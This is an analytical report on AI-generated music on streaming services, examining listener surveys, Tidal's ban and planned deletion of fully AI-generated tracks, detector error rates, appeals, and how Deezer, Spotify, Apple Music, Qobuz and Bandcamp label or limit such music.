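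If 3.5% of people switched from positive to negative views, that would produce the whole seven-point fall, because each switch lowers the positive share and raises the negative one. If exactly a third of people were indifferent in both months, positive views fell from about 27% to 23%, and negative views rose from about 40% to 43%. Audrey Schomer, who wrote Luminate's report, said that the decline did come from people who had switched in this way.

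Luminate asked about partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics, and about fully AI-generated music, which people viewed more negatively. The decline was sharpest among young people. People particularly disliked new songs that imitate an existing artist's style or sound. Some services have said they want to offer fans this kind of feature. Luminate did not ask why people had changed their minds, but Schomer suggested that musicians' campaigns, tiredness with AI and young people's worries about jobs may have contributed.

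### Stated dislike and actual listening

The share of people who say they would avoid AI-generated music varies with the question. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated songs, and 41% wanted to filter them out. Bain's *In an AI age people still want the radio star* reports that about 62% of US consumers would be less likely to engage with such music or would not engage at all. Bain's 2025 question also covered music made partly with AI and counted people who would only be less keen, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect a stronger dislike.

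Only some of the trends in the Ipsos figures suggest growing rejection of AI-generated songs. The share who would skip them rose from 40% to 43%, but the share who wanted a filter fell from 45% to 41%. Curiosity also declined, though 61% would still listen at least once. The 43% and 61% add up to 104%, so at least 4% of streaming users gave both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because someone can try one AI-generated song out of curiosity and skip the rest.

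Listeners who dislike AI-generated music can act on that dislike only if they know which songs are AI-generated, and the listening tests suggest that most people cannot tell by ear. On a service without labels, someone who intends to skip these songs will therefore play some of them, and may save the ones they like. So high disapproval of AI-generated music is compatible with Deezer's finding that 57% of new subscribers had it in their playlists.

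Lanternier told Terroy that people who like an AI-generated song replay it as they would any other, but that they show "much less attachment to AI artists". He gave no figures, though his remark fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a hit helps an AI artist's later songs less than it helps a human artist's.

Weaker attachment has several possible causes. Fans of a human singer can see a concert or follow the singer's life, and most AI artists offer nothing comparable. Some AI artists also release so many songs that even a devoted audience would play each one less often. Deezer's listeners may also find it harder to discover an AI artist's next song because Deezer does not recommend it.

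The low share of AI-generated music in total listening is also poor evidence that people reject it, because hardly anyone has heard most of these songs. A better test would be to play the same AI-generated songs to two random groups of listeners, labeling them for only one group, and compare how often people skip and save them. If the label made no difference, it would suggest that the 43% who say they would skip such songs rarely act on that intention.

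In 2025, 69% of respondents also said that payouts for fully AI-generated music should be lower than for human-made music, and 68% of German respondents said so in 2026. A listener can hold this view and still replay an AI-generated song.

Deezer's new filter will soon provide some evidence of how many listeners act to avoid AI-generated music. If far fewer than 41% of its users switch the filter on, the survey will have overstated how much people want to avoid such music, though some users may not know the filter exists. Even a high figure would describe only Deezer's customers, who are likely to care more than most listeners because the service advertises its openness about AI.

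## Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music

Tidal's listeners already had a filter like the one Deezer plans. According to Tidal's support page, they could turn off AI-labelled recordings in the settings, which stopped the recordings from playing and removed them from that person's recommendations within days. The labels came from a policy that Tidal published on 29 June 2026, less than five months before it decided to delete the music.

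### The June policy

Under the June policy, Tidal accepted fully AI-generated tracks but immediately stopped paying royalties on them. From 15 July it also gave them an "AI" badge and removed any that impersonated artists or were linked to fraud, Music Business Worldwide reported. The same standards applied to Tidal Upload, a tool for independent artists, so nobody could use it to sell fully AI-generated songs directly to fans. Tony Gervino, Tidal's editor-in-chief, wrote that many subscribers "do not want to be exposed to" such music, The Next Web (2026) reported.

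The policy left two questions open. TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music* noted that the policy defined AI-generated music as "wholly or substantially" generated, but Tidal acted only against fully AI-generated tracks. Tidal also acknowledged a debate about whether songs from generators that use properly licensed music should earn royalties.

Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its owner Block, said in November that labelling and demonetising AI music "wasn't enough to stem the tide", according to Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026). This is unsurprising, because an uploader can send a song to many services through one distributor. Losing Tidal's royalties still leaves those from Spotify, a far larger service, and omitting Tidal would save little or nothing. Tidal's refusal to pay therefore gave uploaders hardly any reason to send it fewer songs.

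### The November rules

The new rules start on 9 December. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, lists three of them:

- Tidal will delete every track in its catalogue that it determines to be fully AI-generated, and expects to finish by the beginning of 2027.
- Distributors may no longer deliver such tracks.
- Tidal will reject a delivery if its metadata, the descriptive information that comes with the audio, states that only AI tools made the track.

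Tidal will also check the audio, because the metadata rule relies on uploaders to tell the truth. In June, uploaders who declared that a song was AI-generated lost Tidal's royalties for it. From 9 December, Tidal will keep declared songs off the service, which gives uploaders a stronger reason to hide their use of AI. The prohibition on distributors may not help much either. In Wu and colleagues' test, four of the five distributors with policies against AI-generated music accepted every AI-generated song they received.

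Tidal's ban covers only fully AI-generated recordings, so AI-assisted tracks and AI-generated compositions are still allowed. This leaves a loophole, because someone could generate a song, replace one instrument with a real one and argue that the result is no longer fully AI-generated. Aubard (2026), in *Tidal serre la vis*, expects artists to increasingly need to document how they made a recording.

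*Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) suggests watching whether the AI share of deliveries falls sharply after the deadline, which would mean that the filter is working. But the share that Tidal detects would also fall if uploaders learned to disguise their songs. The total number of deliveries could help distinguish the two, since it should drop by tens of thousands of tracks a day if distributors stop sending AI-generated songs but stay about the same if uploaders disguise them.

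### Tidal's figures

Tidal classified 43% of the tracks it received in the 90 days before the announcement as fully AI-generated. On 6 November, the share was above 60%. Andersen expects Tidal to reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day. If those make up 43% of submissions, Tidal receives 186,000 to 198,000 tracks a day, about 110,000 of them not fully AI-generated.

These numbers are close to Deezer's, which were nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June and about as many other tracks. The two companies probably receive many of the same tracks but use different detectors, so their agreement is some evidence that neither is badly wrong about the scale.

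The 60% share on 6 November is harder to interpret because distributors could have delivered more AI-generated tracks or fewer human-made ones that day. If Tidal received its usual 110,000 or so human-made tracks, a 60% share would mean about 165,000 AI-generated ones, twice the normal number.

Tidal has tagged about 27 million tracks as AI-generated, or 6.3% of its catalogue, and attributes 94% of them to Suno. That percentage covers only the tracks Tidal detected, so it overstates Suno's share if the detector misses a larger share of songs from less common generators. The ban depends heavily on recognising Suno's output. If Suno changed its model in a way that altered the traces it leaves in the audio, Tidal could miss most new AI-generated songs until it updated its detector.

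Nobody played 96% of the tagged tracks in the previous three months. Andersen, quoted in Giella's report, overstated this finding when he wrote that "96 percent of all AI-generated songs receive zero plays at all". Tidal measured only three months of plays on its own service. At 80,000 a day, more than 7 million of the 27 million tracks would have arrived during those months and had less time to be played. Houghton misread the figure by writing that 96% of listeners ignore the music. The percentage is a share of tracks, and it does not show how many people played the other 4%.

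To show that AI-generated music is unusually unpopular, Tidal would also need to publish the share of human-made tracks that nobody played. That share may be high too, because a catalogue of more than 400 million tracks contains a lot of obscure music. Wu and colleagues found that AI-generated tracks on Spotify were more likely than human-made ones to have few plays, but most human-made tracks had few plays too.

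### Why reports give both 27 and 29 million

The Irish Times' *Tidal bans AI-generated music, plans to delete 27m songs* (2026) uses the number of tracks that Tidal had already tagged when it announced the ban. Houghton used 29 million, which is Andersen's estimate of how many tracks Tidal will have deleted by the time it finishes.

Boles pointed out that none of the reports explained the gap. New deliveries probably account for more than half of it. Tidal announced the ban 15 days before it takes effect, and 80,000 to 85,000 AI-generated tracks a day would add another 1.2 to 1.3 million by then. The remaining 700,000 or so could be older tracks that Tidal has yet to identify, or the result of rounding.

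### Ircam Amplify's detector

Tidal's detection relies on Ircam Amplify, a company founded in 2019 to sell technology based on research at IRCAM, a French institute for music and sound. Like Deezer's, its detector uses traces in the audio, and it gives each track a probability of being AI-generated. IRCAM says it can check more than 250,000 tracks an hour. At that rate, it could check a day's deliveries to Tidal in under an hour and the whole catalogue in about ten weeks, so Tidal had time to scan everything between June and November.

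Ircam Amplify claims that the detector is 99% accurate and has a false positive rate below 0.02%. When the company launched an earlier version, it claimed 98.5% accuracy, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ircam Amplify unveils AI tool to detect AI-generated music*.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.02% affects many recordings in a catalogue of this size. If 27 million tagged tracks make up 6.3% of the catalogue, Tidal has about 429 million tracks, of which about 400 million are untagged. The number of untagged tracks roughly equals the number of recordings that are not fully AI-generated, and 0.02% of 400 million is 80,000. If Tidal has already scanned the whole catalogue, up to 80,000 of the 27 million tracks it plans to delete were wrongly flagged. New deliveries would add as many as 22 more a day, or about 8,000 a year.

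IRCAM's website gives a much looser limit of "less than 1%". Both statements can be true, since anything below 0.02% is also below 1%. The stricter figure may come from a newer version, different test music or a higher threshold. The table shows what each figure would mean for Tidal.

| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged tracks in the catalogue | Share of Tidal's 27 million tagged tracks | Wrongly flagged new deliveries a day |
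|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 80,000 | 0.3% | 22 |
| 1% | 4 million | 15% | 1,100 |

Liu and colleagues measured a 9.0% false-positive rate for this detector on a small sample. That rate cannot hold across Tidal's catalogue, because it would have produced at least 36 million wrong flags, more than the number of tracks tagged. Their result shows, however, that the rate can be far above 0.02% on some music. Tidal's own rate also depends on how high a probability it requires before counting a track as AI-generated, and Aubard notes that the company has not disclosed its thresholds.

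The number of wrong deletions could be well below 80,000 if Tidal exempts recordings made before music generators existed, though it has not announced such an exemption. For example, if three-quarters of the untagged tracks are that old, the exemption would reduce the number to 20,000.

Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly among musicians. A detector that mistakes one recording for AI-generated music may do the same with others made with the same instruments and software, so a few artists could lose most of their work while nearly everyone else loses nothing. If errors were spread evenly, a false positive rate of 0.02% would give an artist with a 12-track album about a 0.24% chance of losing at least one song.

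The detector also misses some AI-generated songs. If 99% accuracy means it catches 99 of every 100, about 270,000 would remain in the catalogue after the deletions, and roughly 800 more would get through each day.

Nathalie Birocheau, Ircam Amplify's chief executive, told Houghton that the industry needs a partner who is "clear about where the evidence is inconclusive". Tidal has to use that evidence to decide whether to keep or delete each track. Birocheau also recommended that distributors and labels use the same detector before they deliver music. This would stop many AI-generated songs earlier, but a distributor that relied on the detector might refuse a wrongly flagged song, which would keep it off every service and not just Tidal.

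### How artists can challenge a decision

Boles found no description of an appeals process in the reports on the ban, and Aubard found no dispute procedure in Tidal's announcement. Tidal did have an appeals process for its June labels. Before the ban, its support page told artists to appeal through a support form by choosing "AI flag review" and stating that Tidal had wrongly tagged the track. Listeners could use the same form to report AI-generated songs that Tidal had missed.

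The page offered this appeal to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". That condition is stricter than the ban itself, which allows AI-assisted tracks, such as a guitarist's recording cleaned up with AI. If the detector labelled that track fully AI-generated, the guitarist would have a good case but could not honestly say that no AI was involved. Tidal could fix this by asking whether a person performed any part of the recording.

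The page set no deadline for a decision and did not explain what evidence an artist should send or who would judge it. These gaps matter more from December, when Tidal starts deleting songs. Under the June policy, a wrongly tagged song lost royalties but listeners could still find it. Under the new one, it could disappear while the artist waits for an answer. Tidal has not said whether it will restore the song's play count and its place in playlists after a successful appeal.

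If a person spent one minute checking each flagged track before removal, 80,000 rejections a day would take about 1,330 hours, or the full working day of 167 people. Tidal could start by checking the tracks that people play. Only 4% of the tagged tracks, about 1.1 million, had any plays in three months, and a mistake there would affect both a musician and an audience. This would still leave out little-known musicians with no recent plays, who may be the least likely to notice that a song has been removed.

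### The case for deletion

Tidal argues that AI-generated tracks make it harder for subscribers to find the music they want, impersonate real artists and divert royalties. It had already acted on all three problems in June, so it is unclear how much more it gains by deleting the tracks.

The complaint about clutter is the strongest argument for deletion. Tagged tracks still appear in search results and lists of new releases, where someone looking for a new artist may have to scroll past them. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Tidal accepted that new artists need time to find an audience but said that the scale of AI music makes this "different". Tidal has not published how often AI-generated tracks appear in its search results or recommendations. Since nobody plays 96% of them, they may appear rarely. Listeners who minded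 them could already turn them off.

Deleting the tracks will save Tidal some of the cost of storing and indexing them. The immediate saving is small because they make up only 6.3% of the catalogue, but refusing 43% of new deliveries would nearly halve the catalogue's growth rate.

Impersonation seriously harms the artists it affects, but it accounts for few of the tracks that Tidal plans to delete. Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of copying an artist's name, about one for every 415 tracks that carry its AI tag. The June policy already allowed those removals. The ban makes enforcement easier because Tidal no longer has to decide whether a fully AI-generated song impersonates an artist. Tidal will still have to check human-made songs for impersonation separately.

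The argument about royalties supports the June policy better than the November one. Landymore wrote that the AI-generated tracks would have eaten into musicians' income if Tidal had not removed them, but Tidal had already stopped paying for the ones it could identify, and it can't delete the ones it fails to identify. Justin Ray, the founder of Narracomm, defended the ban in Hypebot on the grounds that AI-generated tracks dilute the royalty pool. He proposed removal from the catalogue "or exclusion from the royalty pool", and Tidal had already adopted the second.

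A ban can also help Tidal compete for subscribers. Houghton describes it as a bet that people will choose a service for its human-made music. Tidal risks little, since few subscribers will miss songs that nobody plays. Boles makes the same point and adds that the decision would be much harder for a service whose AI-generated tracks attracted a real audience.

### Listeners who want the music

Some Tidal subscribers play AI-generated songs. The 1.1 million tagged tracks with at least one recent play may include songs that people knew were AI-generated, songs they mistook for human recordings and songs played by bots. Tidal has not published the number of plays or listeners, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people will miss the music.

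If Tidal's subscribers resembled the people who joined Deezer in October, more than half would lose at least one saved track, and many of them would lose only one. But Tidal's audience may differ, and some of its subscribers had already chosen not to hear AI-labelled music.

The newsletter writer zinstrel raised a related objection to the June policy in *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*. Zinstrel had no general complaint about Tidal's tougher approach, but asked why it should stop fans from giving money to the maker of a clearly labeled AI song. Fans who know how a song was made are not deceived when they pay its maker, and direct payments take nothing from the royalty pool. The objection applies more strongly to the ban, which prevents even informed listeners from hearing the song on Tidal.

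Deezer also respects listeners' choices by paying for genuine plays of AI-generated tracks. At 0.28 cents a play, the rate estimated for Spotify, an AI-generated song with 100,000 genuine plays would earn $280, but it would have earned nothing under Tidal's June policy.

Under Deezer's approach, the songs subscribers choose still affect who gets paid. If a service refuses to pay for a song that a subscriber enjoys, that subscriber's money goes to musicians they may never have played. Deezer's approach also reduces the harm from detector errors, because a human musician whose song Deezer wrongly labels as AI-generated still earns royalties from real listeners.

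Tidal said in its June policy that royalties should go to "original works directly produced, written, and performed by people", as 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reported. On this view, a generated song does not earn a share of the royalty pool by attracting listeners, because no person performed it. Deezer's 2025 survey partly supports Tidal's position, since most respondents wanted lower payouts for fully AI-generated music, but they did not say that it should earn nothing.

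The disagreement is mostly about principle, because little money depends on it so far. If AI-generated songs became popular, Deezer would have to defend much larger payments to their uploaders. Tidal's November ban, as announced, covers every fully AI-generated track, even those from a generator whose owner paid for all its training music. That settles, at least for now, the question about licensed generators that Tidal left open in June.

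### Whether Tidal was first

Andersen called Tidal "the first DSP" (digital service provider, or music streaming service) to ban AI music and urged others to follow. Bandcamp, a website where fans can buy music directly from artists, had introduced a ban in January 2026. Its ban is broader than Tidal's because it covers music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI*.

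Whether this disproves Andersen's claim depends on what counts as a streaming service. People can stream songs on Bandcamp, but Landymore excludes it because it is mainly a platform for distributing music. Stereogum described Tidal as "going with the Bandcamp approach".

Qobuz, a smaller subscription service, could be a more direct counterexample. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) reported in June that Qobuz already prohibited fully AI-generated content. But Music Business Worldwide described a narrower rule, under which Qobuz labels such tracks and removes those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams. Giella also reported that Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations. If Music Business Worldwide and Giella are right, Tidal is the first subscription streaming service to ban fully AI-generated music, but the second well-known music platform to do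 so.

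## How other services label, limit or remove AI music

Most large streaming services still carry fully AI-generated songs. A service has to identify these songs before it can treat them differently. It can ask the uploader, analyse the audio or examine the artist's profile.

### Disclosure by the uploader

In March 2026, Apple Music introduced Transparency Tags, which record labels and distributors add to a release's metadata to disclose the use of AI. Separate tags cover the recording, composition, artwork and music video, and one release can carry several. Apple left labels and distributors to decide what counts as AI-generated, as it does with genres and credits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*.

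The tags were optional until August, when Apple emailed its partners. MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reported that partners must now add a tag wherever AI created "a material portion of the content", including any song "primarily derived from a generative AI service". Complete Music Update (2026) quoted a less strict line from the email, "we ask that they tag it as such". The news site 9to5Mac quoted Apple's promise to show listeners the tags as "Made With AI" labels "later this year". These labels do not appear to have launched by 5 December.

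Apple's technical manual for deliveries shows how easily someone can get around the rule. In the October 2026 edition, Apple (2026) still describes the AI field for albums as optional and adds, "If omitted, none is assumed." "Optional" may only mean that Apple's system accepts a release without a tag, as it must for human-made music. But an empty field can mean either that nobody used AI or that somebody did and left out the tag.

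Oliver Schusser, the vice-president in charge of Apple Music, said in April that Apple had its own AI-music detector but still relied on disclosure. *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026) also reported that Apple can verify the tags. The August rule will change little unless Apple uses the detector to find untagged AI songs.

Spotify offers AI Credits, in which artists describe how they used AI in a song. Spotify says artists submit tens of thousands of these credits a day. This total doesn't show how many fully AI-generated songs have a credit, because a musician who used AI only to write a verse can submit one too. WinBuzzer's *Deezer Opens Free AI Music Detector for Playlists on Rival Platforms* (2026) notes that a song without a credit may still involve AI.

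YouTube has required uploaders since 2024 to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, which it then labels. In August 2025, Michigan Public (2025) named YouTube among the companies that, unlike Spotify, were labelling AI content. But the leaked record-label report described earlier found popular AI-generated tracks on YouTube with no AI label.

Record companies want common labels across services. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes a proposal from two trade bodies, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry and the Recording Industry Association of America. An upper-case "AI" would mark recordings whose creative elements came entirely or mainly from AI, including songs with a generated lead vocal. The other label is a lower-case "ai", and listeners could easily confuse the two on a small screen. Common labels would make disclosures easier to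 understand, but uploaders could still make false ones.

Disclosure works worst for songs that uploaders want to pass off as human recordings. It works better for AI-assisted music, because a producer who used AI to clean up a guitar recording has much less reason to hide it.

### Labels from detection

In June 2025, Deezer began showing listeners an AI label on music its detector had identified as AI-generated, which does not require the uploader's cooperation. Listeners can still play the labeled songs.

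Deezer has detected 42 million AI-generated tracks and tagged 14 million albums, or about three tracks per album, so many of these albums must be singles or other short releases. Someone who plays a song from a playlist may never see the label if it appears only on the album's page.

In the notes to the October release, Wendel counts the 42 million tracks only up to August 2026. Deezer's total therefore grew by about 28.6 million tracks in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. The earlier average of 99,000 a day was based on a count running to mid-October.

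New deliveries alone are unlikely to explain an increase that large. Even if Deezer had received 90,000 AI-generated tracks every day from January to June, that would account for only 16.3 million of the total. To reach the other 12.3 million, Deezer would have had to receive almost 200,000 a day in July and August, more than twice as many as Tidal expects to reject. Deezer therefore probably identified several million older tracks late, which makes it more likely that better detection explains part of the rise from 43% to 57%.

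Qobuz also presented its own system in February 2026 for tagging fully AI-generated music in both new and older releases, and WinBuzzer reports that scanning had begun by March. Checking the existing catalogue matters because people's playlists consist largely of songs added to a service before it began scanning.

Labels based on detection fail when the detector misses a song or flags a human recording as AI-generated. Honest uploaders can correct some of the misses. If uploaders disclose one in five fully AI-generated songs and a detector catches 90% of the rest, the two methods together identify 92% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9). Disclosure alone would identify 20%, so the detector adds 72 percentage points.

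The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026) dates the Act's transparency duties to 2 August 2026, though generators already on the market appear to have had until 2 December to add the marks. The marking duty falls on the generator's provider, not the streaming service, so listeners may not see a label.

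### Badges for invented artists

In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles of artists who do not exist. The badge is based on the profile's name and pictures, not the sound of the music. Artists can declare that their profile represents an AI persona, and Spotify's reviewers look for undeclared profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic AI-generated person.

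Since mid-September, the badge has appeared on artist profiles, in search results and beside songs in playlists. A listener who taps it can see whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify identified it. When Spotify's reviewers add a badge, the company notifies the artist, who can then disclose the persona or appeal. Spotify also plans to let listeners report profiles.

The badge suits acts like The Velvet Sundown, which has generated photographs of imaginary musicians. But it misses real people who upload fully AI-generated songs under their own names. It also misses acts that show a cartoon or a landscape instead of a face, a natural choice for someone uploading sleep music.

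Spotify could also make the opposite mistake and give the badge to a songwriter who performs every note but uses a generated photograph of an imaginary singer. An appeal might not help, because the profile would fit Spotify's own definition.

Spotify is starting with artists who have reached certain audience sizes, and it expects to cover the vast majority of profiles that people visit. A separate mark, "Verified by Spotify", confirms that an artist is a real person and covers more than 99% of the artists that listeners search for. Both measures help most when people pay attention to the artist. Someone who plays a study playlist in the background may hear 40 artists without visiting any of their profiles or searching for them.

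Apple has begun to collect similar information. The October edition of its manual added a tag for an artist who appears as "a photorealistic depiction of a human being who does not exist". Like Apple's other AI tags, it relies on the label or distributor to declare the persona.

### Exclusion from recommendations

Deezer excludes tracks it detects as AI-generated from recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners don't have to do anything, and they see no sign that a song is missing. This makes them less likely to come across the songs by chance on Deezer, but they can still find them through search, a link from a friend or another user's playlist. The exclusion also doesn't affect songs they saved before they joined.

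By default, Spotify doesn't recommend AI personas in its editorial or automatic recommendations, except to listeners who follow them. The rule depends on the artist's profile, so Spotify can still recommend a fully AI-generated song by an artist without an invented human face. Spotify also says it tries to keep "spam, slop, or low-effort content" out of recommendations, but this is a judgement about quality, so a polished AI-generated song could still be recommended.

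The rule also gives artists who want streams a reason not to disclose that they are AI personas. An artist who discloses this loses recommendations by default, while one who says nothing keeps them until Spotify's reviewers notice. The only further penalty Spotify describes for staying silent is that the badge shows who made the determination.

Like Deezer, Qobuz labels the AI music its detector identifies and keeps it out of recommendations.

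When a detector wrongly flags a song as AI-generated, excluding it from recommendations does less damage than deleting it, but the damage can still be serious. Fans of a famous singer will search for a new song by name, but a beginner with 30 listeners depends on recommendations to reach anyone else, and may not realise that a wrong label is why no new listeners arrive.

### A filter for the listener

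The filter that Deezer announced in October is an on/off switch, due worldwide before the end of 2026. It does not appear to have launched by 5 December.

When turned on, the switch will hide fully AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists connected with them, from search results. Deezer's chief executive, Lanternier, said that people would be able to remove this music "completely from their streaming experience", but Wendel describes an effect only on search. Deezer already excludes AI-generated music from its recommendations, so the filter would block the other main way that Deezer itself leads listeners to new AI-generated songs.

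An AI-generated song in an imported playlist would presumably stay there and keep playing, so the filter would not affect the songs behind the 57% figure, which people had saved before they joined Deezer. Tidal's filter went further by stopping labelled recordings from playing.

Hiding whole artists also makes mistakes more harmful. Wendel does not explain how many AI-generated tracks it takes for the filter to hide an artist. If one is enough, a band that experimented with a single generated track could vanish from the search results of everyone who uses the filter. An impersonator could cause the same result by placing a generated song on the band's page.

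### Removal

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI-generated tracks that it had linked to fraud or that nobody had played for several months. Most listeners would not notice these deletions, because tracks that only bots play, like unplayed tracks, have no human audience.

The rule about unplayed tracks puts some human-made music at risk of deletion. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 tracks a day that it does not classify as AI-generated. At its stated maximum false positive rate of 0.01%, its detector would wrongly flag about nine human-made tracks a day, or some 3,300 a year. Those with no plays for several months would then qualify for deletion. Most would belong to unknown musicians, who would already have lost the recommendations that might have brought them listeners.

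Despite the deletions announced in July, the notes to Wendel's October release still list removing AI-generated content among "potential future actions" that need careful consideration. This could refer to a general ban like Tidal's, which would go well beyond the July deletions. More likely, Deezer copied the paragraph from an older release, as it seems to have done with the nearby claim that it is the only service to tag AI music.

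Spotify reported removing 75 million spam tracks in 2025, an unknown number of which were AI-generated. Spam can also consist of hundreds of copies of a human recording, and a hobbyist who uploads one generated song is hardly a spammer. Spotify provides credits and badges for AI-made songs, so it does not delete songs just because AI made them.

Spotify also tries to stop impersonation before a song appears. Its Artist Profile Protection tool lets artists review and approve releases delivered under their names. This can keep AI-generated imitations from appearing among an artist's real songs, provided that someone checks the deliveries. If the artist has died, an heir or record label would have to check them.

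Bandcamp's January 2026 ban is broader than Tidal's and relies more on human judgement. Bandcamp asked users to report music that seemed to rely heavily on AI, and it reserved the right to remove music on suspicion of being AI-generated.

User reports are an unreliable way to find AI-generated songs. Most people cannot recognise them by ear, and listeners may also suspect human musicians who work unusually fast or sing through heavy voice effects.

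### What people saw before they moved to Deezer

What the people behind the 57% figure could have known about their saved songs depends on the service they left.

| Previous service | What could identify a fully AI-generated song in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple Music | No "Made With AI" label yet |
| Spotify | An AI credit if the artist disclosed it, or a badge if the artist was an AI persona |
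| YouTube | A label if the uploader disclosed the use of AI |
| Qobuz | A tag if Qobuz's detector recognised the song |
| Tidal | An AI badge, since July, if Tidal identified the song |

Apple Music subscribers who wanted to avoid AI-generated music had no such label to look for. They could have saved a song and played it for a year before moving to Deezer and seeing an AI label for the first time. Spotify's persona badge was only a few weeks old, so most songs people brought from Spotify had entered their playlists without it.

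The import does not transfer labels, so a song can also lose its label. The songwriter with the generated photograph could have a badge on Spotify but no label on Deezer, because Spotify judged the photograph and Deezer judged the audio. A user who switches services might wrongly conclude that one of them had made a mistake.

Deezer's October data could show whether labels affect what people save. Qobuz has used a detector to label AI-generated music since the spring. If the labels have an effect, people who came to Deezer from Qobuz should have added fewer AI-generated songs during the summer than people who came from Apple Music. The comparison would have to account for differences in library size and musical taste. Qobuz attracts listeners who care about sound quality, who may have saved less AI-generated music even without labels.
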